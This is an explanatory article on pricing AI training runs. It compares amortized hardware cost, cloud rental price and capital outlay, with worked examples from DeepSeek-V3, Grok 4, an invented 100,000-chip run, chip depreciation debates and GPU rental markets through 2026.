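# Amortized hardware cost, cloud rental price and capital outlay as measures of what an AI training run costs

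## What a training run uses and why its price is ambiguous

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Software passes data, usually text, through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialized processors running for weeks or months.

There is no single agreed way to price a training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train if the price covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. The estimate rises to $800 million if it covers the cost of buying that hardware. Across the models studied, cloud rental rates gave figures about twice as high, on average, as the first method. The figures differ because they are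 prices of different things, but people quote all of them as "the cost of training".

### The hardware and the time

The processors are accelerators, or chips for short, which are built for AI work. Examples are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Engineers mount them in servers, together with ordinary processors and memory, and stack the servers in racks. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a data center without AI hardware. Air can't carry off that much heat, so coolant flows through metal plates on the equipment, and chillers outside the building expel the heat.

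The servers have to be networked because a training run is one computation split across all of them, and their chips exchange intermediate results throughout. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a server costs about 1.64 times as much as the bare GPUs in it, and that networking multiplies the total by about 1.23. A chip installed in a working cluster therefore costs roughly twice as much as the chip alone. The cluster also needs a building, a cooling plant, electrical substations and backup generators. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI puts the combined cost of construction and computing equipment at $32 billion and the building time at around two years.

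GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models, meaning those that used the most computation when they came out, has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because a developer who started later would have better chips and algorithms.

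### From FLOP to chip-hours

A FLOP (floating point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses, which is easy to confuse in print with FLOP per second, the measure of a chip's speed.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its model database, gives a rule of thumb for the compute used to train a language model of the usual design, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the short pieces of text on which the model trains). DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, is a good example because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives most of the numbers. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

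Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs fall well short of this because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or over the network. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI's methods page gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. Lower values are plausible too. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study of three AI companies, assumes 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. It assumes even lower utilization for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores, because generating text uses the hardware less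 efficiently.

A chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour; most papers write "GPU-hour". A cluster of 2,048 chips, the size DeepSeek used, gets through 49,152 chip-hours in a day. To convert the size of a run into chip-hours, divide it by the work that one chip really does in an hour:

**chip-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)**

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The formula can also be used to estimate utilization from reported chip-hours. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800 chip-hours for pretraining. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the run, so utilization was about 35%. But DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak is higher, and utilization would be lower if measured against that peak.

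Utilization matters for cost because outsiders usually have to guess it, and sometimes developers do too. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a method for training on synthetic text, did not record utilization for every job and assumed 20% when converting chip-hours into FLOP. For a run of known size, assuming 20% instead of 40% doubles the estimated chip-hours and, at a fixed price per chip-hour, the estimated cost.

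### Where the run begins and ends

The final training run is the computation that produces the released model, excluding earlier experiments and failed attempts. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about their models, counts the computation from all stages of this run. Denain and Wu likewise include both pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, which trains it to follow instructions or reason at length. DeepSeek-V3 used 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek states that this total excludes earlier research and test runs.

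In practice, what counts as part of a training run is unclear. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model with published data and code, gives 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, or about 1.38 million chip-hours. The 56 days include restarts after crashes, evaluations between stages, and a post-training stage in which the developers tried four learning rates side by side. That total also counts all 1,024 chips throughout, although the first nine and a half days of pretraining ran on 512. Counting only the hours in which chips worked on the released model would give a smaller number.

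At the companies Denain and Wu studied, final training runs accounted for only about 10–23% of spending on R&D compute, the computing a company uses to develop models. So a low price for a final run doesn't mean the model was cheap to develop, however one prices the chips.

### Why the same run has several prices

Even if a developer has decided what counts as part of a training run and knows the exact number of chip-hours, the run's price is still ambiguous, mainly because the hardware outlasts it.

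According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company used Colossus, a cluster in the United States that then had 200,000 GPUs, for the reinforcement learning of its Grok 4 model. Ten months later, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced that Anthropic, a competitor, would get access to Colossus 1 and use it to serve subscribers of its Claude models. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a passage from SpaceX's filing to go public that gives the payment as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity across Colossus and its successor, Colossus II, where Grok 5 was in training at the time. How much of the original purchase price of Colossus belongs to Grok 4 depends on the rule for dividing the cost of a long-lived machine among its uses, and several rules are reasonable.

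Developers also differ in whether they own their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, while the AI laboratories of Google and Meta belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips. A company that rents gets a bill, though it normally covers much more than a single run. A company that owns its chips has no bill for the run, so any figure has to come from the chips' purchase price or from what another company would have charged to rent them out.

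Chips also do other work before, during and after a training run. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly equally between R&D and inference, which means running finished models for users. A big site can also handle many training runs. Lee estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could already do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, so it would be unreasonable to charge the whole site to any one of them. Doing so would be more reasonable for a run that needs every chip in the building, because nobody could do that run without first finding the money for the building.

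The argument over what DeepSeek-V3 cost came from this ambiguity. DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour and got $5.576 million, although it trained the model on what it calls "our cluster". SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total. But those servers included many more chips than the 2,048 used to train DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, a hedge fund, for trading, inference and research as well as training. The gap between $5.576 million and $1.6 billion therefore reflects both the difference between renting and buying hardware and the difference between one run's cluster and the entire fleet.

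Most published figures use one of three measures:

- **Amortized hardware cost** is the part of the hardware's value that one charges to a run for the time the run uses it, usually with electricity added, and it answers the question of what the run used up.
- **Cloud rental price** is the run's chip-hours multiplied by a market price per chip-hour, and it answers the question of what the market would charge for the same use.
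- **Capital outlay** is the up-front cost of buying the cluster on which the run takes place, whatever else the cluster later does, and it answers the question of what somebody had to finance before the run could start.

Cottier and colleagues consider amortized cost more relevant to the economics of training and deploying models over a long period, and purchase cost more relevant to financial risk and barriers to entry for new developers.

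The choice of cost measure affects compute-based timeline models, which forecast when advanced AI will arrive by estimating when the computation to train it will become affordable. These models divide a projected budget by a projected price of computation. *Transformative AI and Compute* separates the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model into these parts, plus an adjustment for better algorithms. If the budget is for buying clusters but the price per FLOP is a rental price, the division gives the wrong amount of computation, so both must use the same measure of cost.

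### An invented run for comparison

Real runs make poor test cases for comparing the measures, since some of the inputs are nearly always secret. An invented run avoids the problem. Its inputs are stipulations, in round numbers, and describe no actual cluster:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 |
| Purchase price per chip, including servers and networking | $40,000 |
| Length of the run | 100 days |
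| Power draw per chip | 1.5 kW |
| Electricity price | $0.08 per kWh |
| Rental price | $2.50 per chip-hour |
| Peak speed per chip (that of an H100) | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second |
| Utilization | one-third |

The run uses 100,000 chips × 100 days × 24 hours = 240 million chip-hours. Each chip performs a third of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 3,600 seconds per hour the whole run performs about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

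The invented run is realistic in size. Epoch AI's guide to data centers puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on hardware equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, so the invented run is a little more than half as large. It lasts about as long as GPT-4's training run did. Cotra also assumed one-third utilization, and the price of $2.50 per chip-hour is within the range of $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu used. The power figure is higher than the H100's own rating of 0.7 kW because it includes the rest of the server and overhead such as cooling. Nvidia's standard H100 server draws 10.2 kW for eight chips, or nearly 1.3 kW each, and Epoch AI's allowance for overhead raises that to about 1.4 kW.

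The purchase price and the rental price are separate assumptions, so they need not be consistent with each other. The table also leaves out how quickly the chips are assumed to lose value, which is needed to calculate the amortized hardware cost.

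## Amortized hardware cost

Calculating the amortized hardware cost of a training run requires the chips' purchase price, their age and the rate at which they lose value. The price and age are matters of fact, though companies often keep them secret. Choosing the rate requires judgment, and in 2025 and 2026 investors and technology companies disagreed about it by a factor of two.

### The calculation step by step

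Cottier and colleagues set out the method in full, most recently in a revision of February 2025. They start with what one chip costs as part of a working cluster:

**acquisition cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23**

The server factor is the price of an eight-GPU server divided by the price of eight separate GPUs. Its value of 1.64 is the average for the Nvidia P100 (1.54), V100 (1.69) and A100 (1.66). The network factor of 1.23 comes from an Nvidia reference design in which the network between servers is about 19% of the cluster's cost (100/81 is about 1.23). Multiplying by both factors gives an installed cost of about $30,000 for an A100 that sold for $15,000 in 2020. Where the researchers knew the price of a whole server, they divided it by the number of GPUs and applied only the network factor.

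The next step is the chip's value on the day the run starts:

**start value = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × age in years)**

The 0.14 is in orders of magnitude per year, so a chip's value falls by a factor of 10^0.14, or about 1.38, every year. The chip keeps 72% of its value after one year, 52% after two and 20% after five. Cottier and colleagues counted a chip's age from 90 days after the GPU went on sale, to allow for delivery. When the start of training was unknown, they counted back from the model's publication, allowing 60 days for evaluation and writing plus the length of the run.

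The 0.14 is the rate at which new GPUs have improved in computation per dollar, measured on 32-bit arithmetic. It does not come from prices of used chips. The reasoning is that if this year's chip does 38% more work per dollar than last year's, a buyer has no reason to pay the old price for last year's chip.

The cost of the run is then the value lost between its first and last day. The exact formula needs the number of chips and the length of the run separately. Outsiders more often have an estimate of chip-hours, so the researchers used an approximation:

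**amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.322**

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.322 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. The approximation overestimates the loss slightly because it ignores that a chip has less value left to lose as the run goes on. It gives a loss of 32% for a year-long run, when the exact figure is 28%, but the gap is negligible for a 100-day run.

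Electricity comes on top:

**electricity cost = price per kWh × rated power × average share of rated power × data center overhead × chip-hours**

Cottier and colleagues assumed that GPU servers draw 75% of their rated power on average and TPU servers 43%. They added 10% for cooling and power distribution at the biggest operators' data centers and 25% elsewhere. Across the models they studied, electricity averaged 9% of the total cost, the chips 44%, the rest of the servers 29% and the network 17%.

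The hypothetical run uses 240 million chip-hours on a cluster that cost $4 billion. If the hardware is new, the formula gives a hardware cost of $353 million. Electricity adds about $29 million (240 million chip-hours × 1.5 kW per chip × $0.08 per kWh). If the chips were already a year old, the hardware cost of the same run, with the same result, would be $256 million.

### Growth to 2023 and the estimates since

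The study began with a database of 796 notable models. Cottier and colleagues kept the 276 released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that had an estimate of training compute, then selected the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models at their release. The amortized cost of these models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the first version of the study, reported the same growth rate from up to 45 models, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

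The growth rate is more robust than the dollar figures. When Cottier and colleagues changed the depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.10, costs fell by 15% on average, and at 0.18 they rose by 10%. The growth rate barely changed in either case. The effect on cost is small because a faster rate lowers the chips' value at the start of the run but raises the share of that value the run uses up. New chips have not yet lost value when the run starts, so a faster rate only raises the cost of the run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the improvement in chip performance per dollar since 2023 as 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the hardware cost of the invented run would be $429 million instead of $353 million.

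Individual estimates are very uncertain. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, so the range around their $40 million estimate for GPT-4 is $12 million to $160 million. They could check only two models against developers' figures, and both were small models from 2022, so the comparison can't settle much. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, while the amortized estimate was $700,000. For BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, the final run's share of the budget works out at about $1.2 million, against an estimate of $800,000. Both estimates are low, as one would expect if the developers' figures were prices for computing time, which also cover the provider's building, staff and profit.

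Newer models have exceeded the study's highest figures, $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In Epoch AI's updated table, in 2023 dollars, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B of July 2024 cost $50 million and xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025 cost $500 million. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost grew by a factor of about 3 a year, faster than the study's trend, though two models are too few to establish a new one. Epoch AI now puts the general growth rate of training costs at 3.5 times a year.

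In a separate, more detailed estimate, Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million for depreciation and power, assuming 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Power accounts for about $40 million of this at the middle of the assumed price range of $0.08 to $0.20 per kWh. The chip-hours are the least reliable input, because they rest on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

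No published estimate exceeds Grok 4's by much, if at all. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's amortized estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run on the chart cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. This does not show that costs stopped rising in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Without these figures, outsiders have little data for estimating what those models cost to train.

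### Chips without a price and costs without a line

Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so they have no purchase price to amortize. Of the 41 models in the study, 19 have costs that depend on estimated TPU prices. The growth rate for the other 22 is higher, at 3.0 times a year in the study's table and 2.9 in its text.

Cottier and colleagues made a low and a high estimate of the cost of a TPU. The low estimate is the estimated manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100, scaled by the TPU's performance and adjusted for the difference in release dates. It leaves out Google's chip design costs, which are spread over fewer chips than Nvidia's. The high estimate is the price a GPU with the same performance would have sold for, which includes Nvidia's markup. For the fourth TPU generation, the two estimates were $2,203 and $12,119. The study uses their geometric mean, $5,176, and its figures for all four generations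 are about $5,000.

A geometric mean of two numbers that differ by a factor of more than five is a guess, though a sensible one. Using it also means that the study compares Google's runs at something close to production cost with other companies' runs at retail prices. In Epoch AI's table, Gemini Ultra used 2.4 times as much computation as GPT-4 and cost three-quarters as much. Part of that difference is probably real, because Google avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin by making its own chips, but how much depends on how accurate the $5,000 figure is.

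For every model, Cottier and colleagues also leave out the interest on the money that bought the hardware, the building with its cooling and power supply, and the people who run and maintain it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a study of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center, which needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers account for 60% of its total cost of ownership. Some of the other 40% is presumably networking and electricity, which the amortized method includes, but a good part of it is costs the method leaves out.

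If the owner of the hypothetical cluster pays 8% annual interest on the $4 billion, the interest over 100 days is $88 million, three times the electricity bill. An owner who paid cash would still bear this kind of cost, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere.

### Economic and accounting depreciation

Economic depreciation is the fall in an asset's market value. Accounting depreciation spreads the purchase price over the years a company expects to use the asset, usually in equal annual charges (the straight-line method). *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. Extending its expected life from four years to eight cuts the annual charge from $10,000 to $5,000, "though nothing real has changed".

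Cottier and colleagues try to estimate economic depreciation without observing what used chips sell for. In Rajgopal's terms, they infer a chip's exit value (what a buyer would pay for it today) from its replacement value (what the same computing capability would cost new). The two values can differ. In a shortage, for instance, buyers pay high prices for old chips because they can't get new ones. Cottier and colleagues list the A100 at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a fall of 17%, while their depreciation rate implies a fall of 48% over two years. A used A100 would have sold for less than a new one, so this comparison somewhat overstates the formula's error, but it still suggests that the true loss in those years was smaller than the formula implies.

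A straight line is easier to calculate. The invented cluster loses $4 billion divided by its useful life every year, and the run is responsible for 100/365 of one year's loss:

| How the hardware loses value | Hardware | With electricity | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line over six years | $183 million | $211 million | $0.88 |
| Straight line over five years | $219 million | $248 million | $1.03 |
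| Straight line over three years | $365 million | $394 million | $1.64 |
| Cottier and colleagues' formula, new hardware | $353 million | $382 million | $1.59 |

For new hardware, the formula gives nearly the same charge as three-year straight-line depreciation, but it still values the chips at 38% of their purchase price after three years. Its charge for the invented run is high only because the chips lose value fastest, in dollars, when they are new. From about a year and a half onward, its yearly charge is lower than that of five-year straight-line depreciation.

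### Whether chips last three years or six

Until about 2020, the large cloud companies depreciated their servers over three or four years. Amazon was the first to lengthen this period (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and by 2023 Amazon, Microsoft and Google all used six years. They made the change before the big wave of spending on AI hardware, based on experience with ordinary servers, which can move to undemanding work such as web hosting as they age. Meta announced a life of five and a half years for most of its servers and network equipment in its annual report for 2024. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, uses six years, while Tunguz, an investor, lists four for its competitor Nebius.

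These choices can substantially change reported profit. Elder reports in *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its 2023 earnings guidance by $3 billion when it extended the useful life of its data center equipment. In 2025, Amazon cut the useful life of some servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing "an increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). ARPU, a business newsletter, puts the effect on Amazon's operating income for that year at about $700 million.

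The best-known critic of the long depreciation lives is Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry thinks the industry could understate depreciation by as much as $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He argues that Nvidia now releases new products every 12 to 18 months, so a chip in its sixth year competes with chips several generations newer that do much more work for the same electricity. Some analysts had already criticized CoreWeave on similar grounds, saying that an honest schedule would write off its chips in three years instead of six (Fortune, 2025).

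The companies reply that old chips are still in use. According to Advisor Perspectives, CoreWeave said it was "incredibly comfortable" with six years and pointed to customers who sign up again for older processors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that better software keeps even old hardware productive for longer, according to Rajgopal. Nvidia's finance chief told investors in August 2026 that the company's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve".

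How long the chips physically last is the easiest part to check, and the evidence supports the companies. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud shut down its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch and that Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. Neither did so because the chips had stopped working. The failure rate of 9% a year that pessimists often cite comes from Meta's count of interruptions while training Llama 3, and most GPU memory errors need only a restart. Tunguz uses that rate to project that 27% of GPUs fail within three years. Zeoli prefers the records of Delta, an American academic cluster, where technicians replaced six cards. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for its A100s and 0.82% for its H100s, although the H100 figure is based on only two cards in 146 days.

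Burry can accept all this, because a chip that works may still earn too little to be worth running. Rental prices are better evidence of what a chip can earn, but they have changed direction. In March 2025, Fortune reported that rents for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had fallen dramatically within a year. That June, Amazon cut its prices for some Nvidia GPUs by as much as 45%, according to ARPU. ARPU also quotes a joke by Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, that once the next generation was shipping "you couldn't give Hoppers away".

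Duprey cites the head of Silicon Data, a firm that tracks GPU rents, who said that by late 2026 prices for certain older chips had risen as newer generations arrived. CoreWeave has a contract through 2029 for a cluster of A100s, a chip from 2020, according to The Motley Fool's *I Think You Missed CoreWeave's Zero-Cost-Basis Engine*. The same article describes a five-year, $2.6 billion loan to CoreWeave, made against customer contracts that average three years, so the lenders are counting on the chips to keep earning money after those contracts end.

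This is strong evidence against a useful life of three years, but weaker evidence for six than it may seem. The high rents come from a shortage, and Duprey points out that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease it and weaken demand for older chips. Resale prices would be more direct evidence, since they measure what a chip is worth rather than what it earns in an hour. But the market for used AI chips is thin, as Rajgopal notes, and its prices swing with shortages and gluts. A chip can also lose value while its rent holds steady. If it earns the same rent every year for six years and then nothing, the income it has left to earn falls each year by a sixth of the original total.

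In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an analysis for investors, Cooper (2026) finds the companies' useful lives reasonable and sees the problems elsewhere in the accounting rules. American rules don't require a company to split an asset into parts with different lives. When a company changes its estimate of a useful life, it applies the change only to future years. Suppose a company buys a server for $40,000, plans to write it off over four years, and after two years extends the life to six. It has written off $20,000 and now spreads the other $20,000 over four more years, so the yearly charge drops from $10,000 to $5,000. The hardware cost of a training run in the third year would then appear to be half that of an identical run in the second.

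The cost of a training run may depend less on how long the chips last than on how quickly they lose value early on. Zeoli argues that six years isn't too long a life, but that a GPU earns most of its money early, which no large cloud company's depreciation schedule reflects. If that is right, a chip can last eight years and still lose a third of its value in the first. Developers train their largest models mostly on new chips, so the economic cost of such a run could be close to the three-year figure of $365 million even if the six-year life in the owner's accounts is accurate. The rising rents of 2026 are evidence against this, at least for that year. Five years, the life Amazon now uses for part of its equipment, is a reasonable middle value for the invented run, but its hardware cost could plausibly be anywhere from $183 million to $365 million.

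### Who pays for idle hours

Every version of the calculation so far charges the run only for depreciation during the 100 days it lasts. That is fair only if the depreciation on the remaining days is charged to other work, so the cluster has to be busy all the time.

Clusters aren't. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle while researchers wait between runs, fix bugs or deal with failed jobs, and that final training runs keep the hardware busy more consistently. The chips lose value in idle hours too, and somebody has to pay for it. If all work on the cluster shares this cost in proportion to the hours it uses, the run's fair share is the calendar charge divided by the fraction of hours in which the cluster is in use:

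| Useful life | Always in use | In use 80% of the time | In use 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $183 million | $228 million | $304 million |
| Five years | $219 million | $274 million | $365 million |
| Three years | $365 million | $457 million | $609 million |

A training run has the same amortized hardware cost on a cluster that lasts five years but sits idle 40% of the time as on one that lasts three years and is never idle. Utilization therefore matters as much as useful life, although useful life gets nearly all the public attention. Outsiders usually can't see a company's utilization.

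If engineers spend the first three months installing and testing the hypothetical cluster, it loses $310 million in value before training starts, at Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate. Their formula doesn't assign this loss to any run. The delay also lowers the run's calculated cost from $353 million to $326 million, because the chips are older when training begins.

Equal sharing isn't always right, though. A company might keep spare chips to serve users at peak hours, and there is no good reason to charge a training run for those. If a developer is deciding whether to do one more run on chips that would otherwise stand idle, the extra cost is little more than the electricity, which is $29 million for a run the size of the invented one. The average cost is the better guide for a developer who has to buy new chips for every additional run. The leading companies are closer to that situation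 while chips are scarce.

Published amortized estimates generally don't correct for idle time. Without that correction, and assuming the chips last five years, the hypothetical run costs $248 million, or about $1.03 per chip-hour. This somewhat understates an owner's cost because it also leaves out interest and the cost of the building, both of which a company that rents out chips has to recover from its customers.

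## Cloud rental price

A rental price includes interest and the cost of the building, and it is much easier to use than an amortized estimate:

**cost of the run = chip-hours × price per chip-hour**

At $2.50 per chip-hour, the hypothetical run's 240 million chip-hours cost $600 million. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the chips cost, how old they are or how fast they lose value. The hard part is choosing the price, because the same chip rents at several different prices on the same day.

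### List, spot, contract and bulk prices

The on-demand price is the posted hourly rate for a customer who can stop renting at any time. The spot price is usually lower because it is for spare capacity that the provider can take back. A reserved contract fixes the price for months or years, and the customer pays whether or not they use the chips. The biggest developers negotiate bulk leases privately, often for clusters that haven't been built yet.

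Posted prices are the easiest rental prices to find but the least representative. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, contracts account for most of the rental market by value, and their prices are rarely public. Providers of on-demand chips tend to let occupancy vary rather than adjust the posted price, so it stays flat for long periods and then jumps. Bulk leases usually run for five years and cover 50 megawatts or more, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Often a large cloud company signs the lease and passes the capacity on to an AI developer for a share of the revenue. Lenders trust the cloud company's credit, so the owner of the chips can borrow more cheaply. SemiAnalysis sells data on rental prices and arranges some rentals, so it knows this market well but has a stake in it.

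Spheron, a competing cloud provider, compared H100 prices in July and October 2026. On-demand prices ran from $2.39 an hour at Spheron to about $6.88 at Amazon. CoreWeave charged $6.16 on demand and about $2.46 for spot capacity, so prices for the same type of chip differed by a factor of 2.5 even within one provider. If the invented run used H100s, it would cost $574 million at Spheron's on-demand price and $1.65 billion at Amazon's.

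Large customers negotiate, so no developer would pay $1.65 billion for that run. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes and found that real prices could be far below posted prices. They concluded that the posted price for a three-year commitment was closest, on average, to what a developer would be offered, even for a shorter rental.

A rental contract can commit a developer to more chip time than a training run needs. If a developer rents 100,000 chips for a year at $2.50 per chip-hour, the bill is $2.19 billion, and a 100-day run on all of them accounts for $600 million, or 27%. The run's cost is then a share of a longer commitment, much as a depreciation charge is a share of a purchase. The developer has to find other work for the chips during the rest of the year or sublet them, as some renters did in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

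### Rents through 2026

H100 rents rose in late 2025 and early 2026, when most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as Nvidia delivered Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38%. The rise may have been smaller in China. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites local sources who estimate an increase of 20%–30% over roughly the same period.

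Demand grew because more people were using AI agents, open models and image and video generators. Supply also tightened as memory chips became much more expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. SemiAnalysis reported that by March, half the providers it asked had no room for a customer who wanted just 64 Hopper chips.

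Rental prices were still high in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on October 16, up 4.6% in 30 days. The median advertised on-demand price that week was $3.53. The two figures come from different samples and periods, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of the discount customers get.

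| Date | Type of price | H100, per hour | The invented run |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | $408 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | $564 million |
| March 2026 | Spot index | $2.82 | $677 million |
| October 2026 | Index of completed rentals | $2.74 | $658 million |
| October 2026 | Median advertised on-demand price | $3.53 | $847 million |

The spot figure for March comes from a SemiAnalysis price table. It is higher than the contract price for the same month, although spot capacity is less reliable. This can happen in a shortage, when customers with contracts keep their old rates and everyone else bids for the remaining capacity.

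Newer chips cost several times as much per hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, both Blackwell chips, on November 28. They do more work per hour, so a training run on Blackwell needn't cost three or four times as much. SemiAnalysis found that H100s could still be the best value for training, which helps explain why their rental prices held up.

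The rental price of the invented run would have risen by $156 million between October 2025 and March 2026, with no change in the chips, the computation or the model. Anyone comparing runs from different years therefore has to choose between the rents of each period, which are better for working out what a developer had to pay, and one fixed price, which is better for comparing how much hardware time the runs used.

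### The Colossus lease as a bulk price

Bulk prices are normally secret, but SpaceX had to disclose some of its own when it went public. Anthropic is to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, which comes to nearly $45 billion by May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Dividing the monthly payment by the number of chips and the 730 hours in an average month gives a price per chip-hour, which depends heavily on which chips one counts.

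Anthropic's announcement in early May described only Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that by June, SpaceX's prospectus described about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus and Colossus II. Dividing the payment by the chip-hours gives $7.78 per chip-hour for the first count and $5.27 for the second. The second count is the better match because the prospectus reports it together with the payment.

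The $5.27 rate is itself an average over very different chips. Robonomics' *SpaceX*, an investor's newsletter, assumes that the lease covers 200,000 Hopper chips and 125,000 Blackwell chips. If the Hopper chips rented for $2.35 an hour, the one-year price in March, the rest of the payment would come to $9.94 per Blackwell chip-hour. That is close to the $10.50 on-demand price that Robonomics found at CoreWeave for the GB200. The mix is a guess, but if it is roughly right, neither type of chip would rent for close to $5.27 an hour on its own.

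Google, SpaceX's second large customer, pays more than twice as much per chip as its first. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or $11.46 per chip-hour. Robonomics thinks these are mainly Blackwell chips. The Next Web reports that Google called the lease "bridge capacity", meaning it covers a shortage until other chips arrive.

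The length of the commitment also matters. Under the June terms, either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Anthropic had firmly committed to only about six months of a lease that newspapers valued at $45 billion. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said his company had asked for the short term. An analyst at Moody's told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX could charge a premium because customers needed the capacity immediately. The price also covers ordinary processors, storage and networking. SpaceX charged less in May and June, while it was still delivering chips.

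The Colossus 1 lease is a poor guide to the price of a training run. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic uses the cluster for inference because its mixture of chips made it inefficient for training. In a training run, chips of different speeds have to exchange results at every step, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones.

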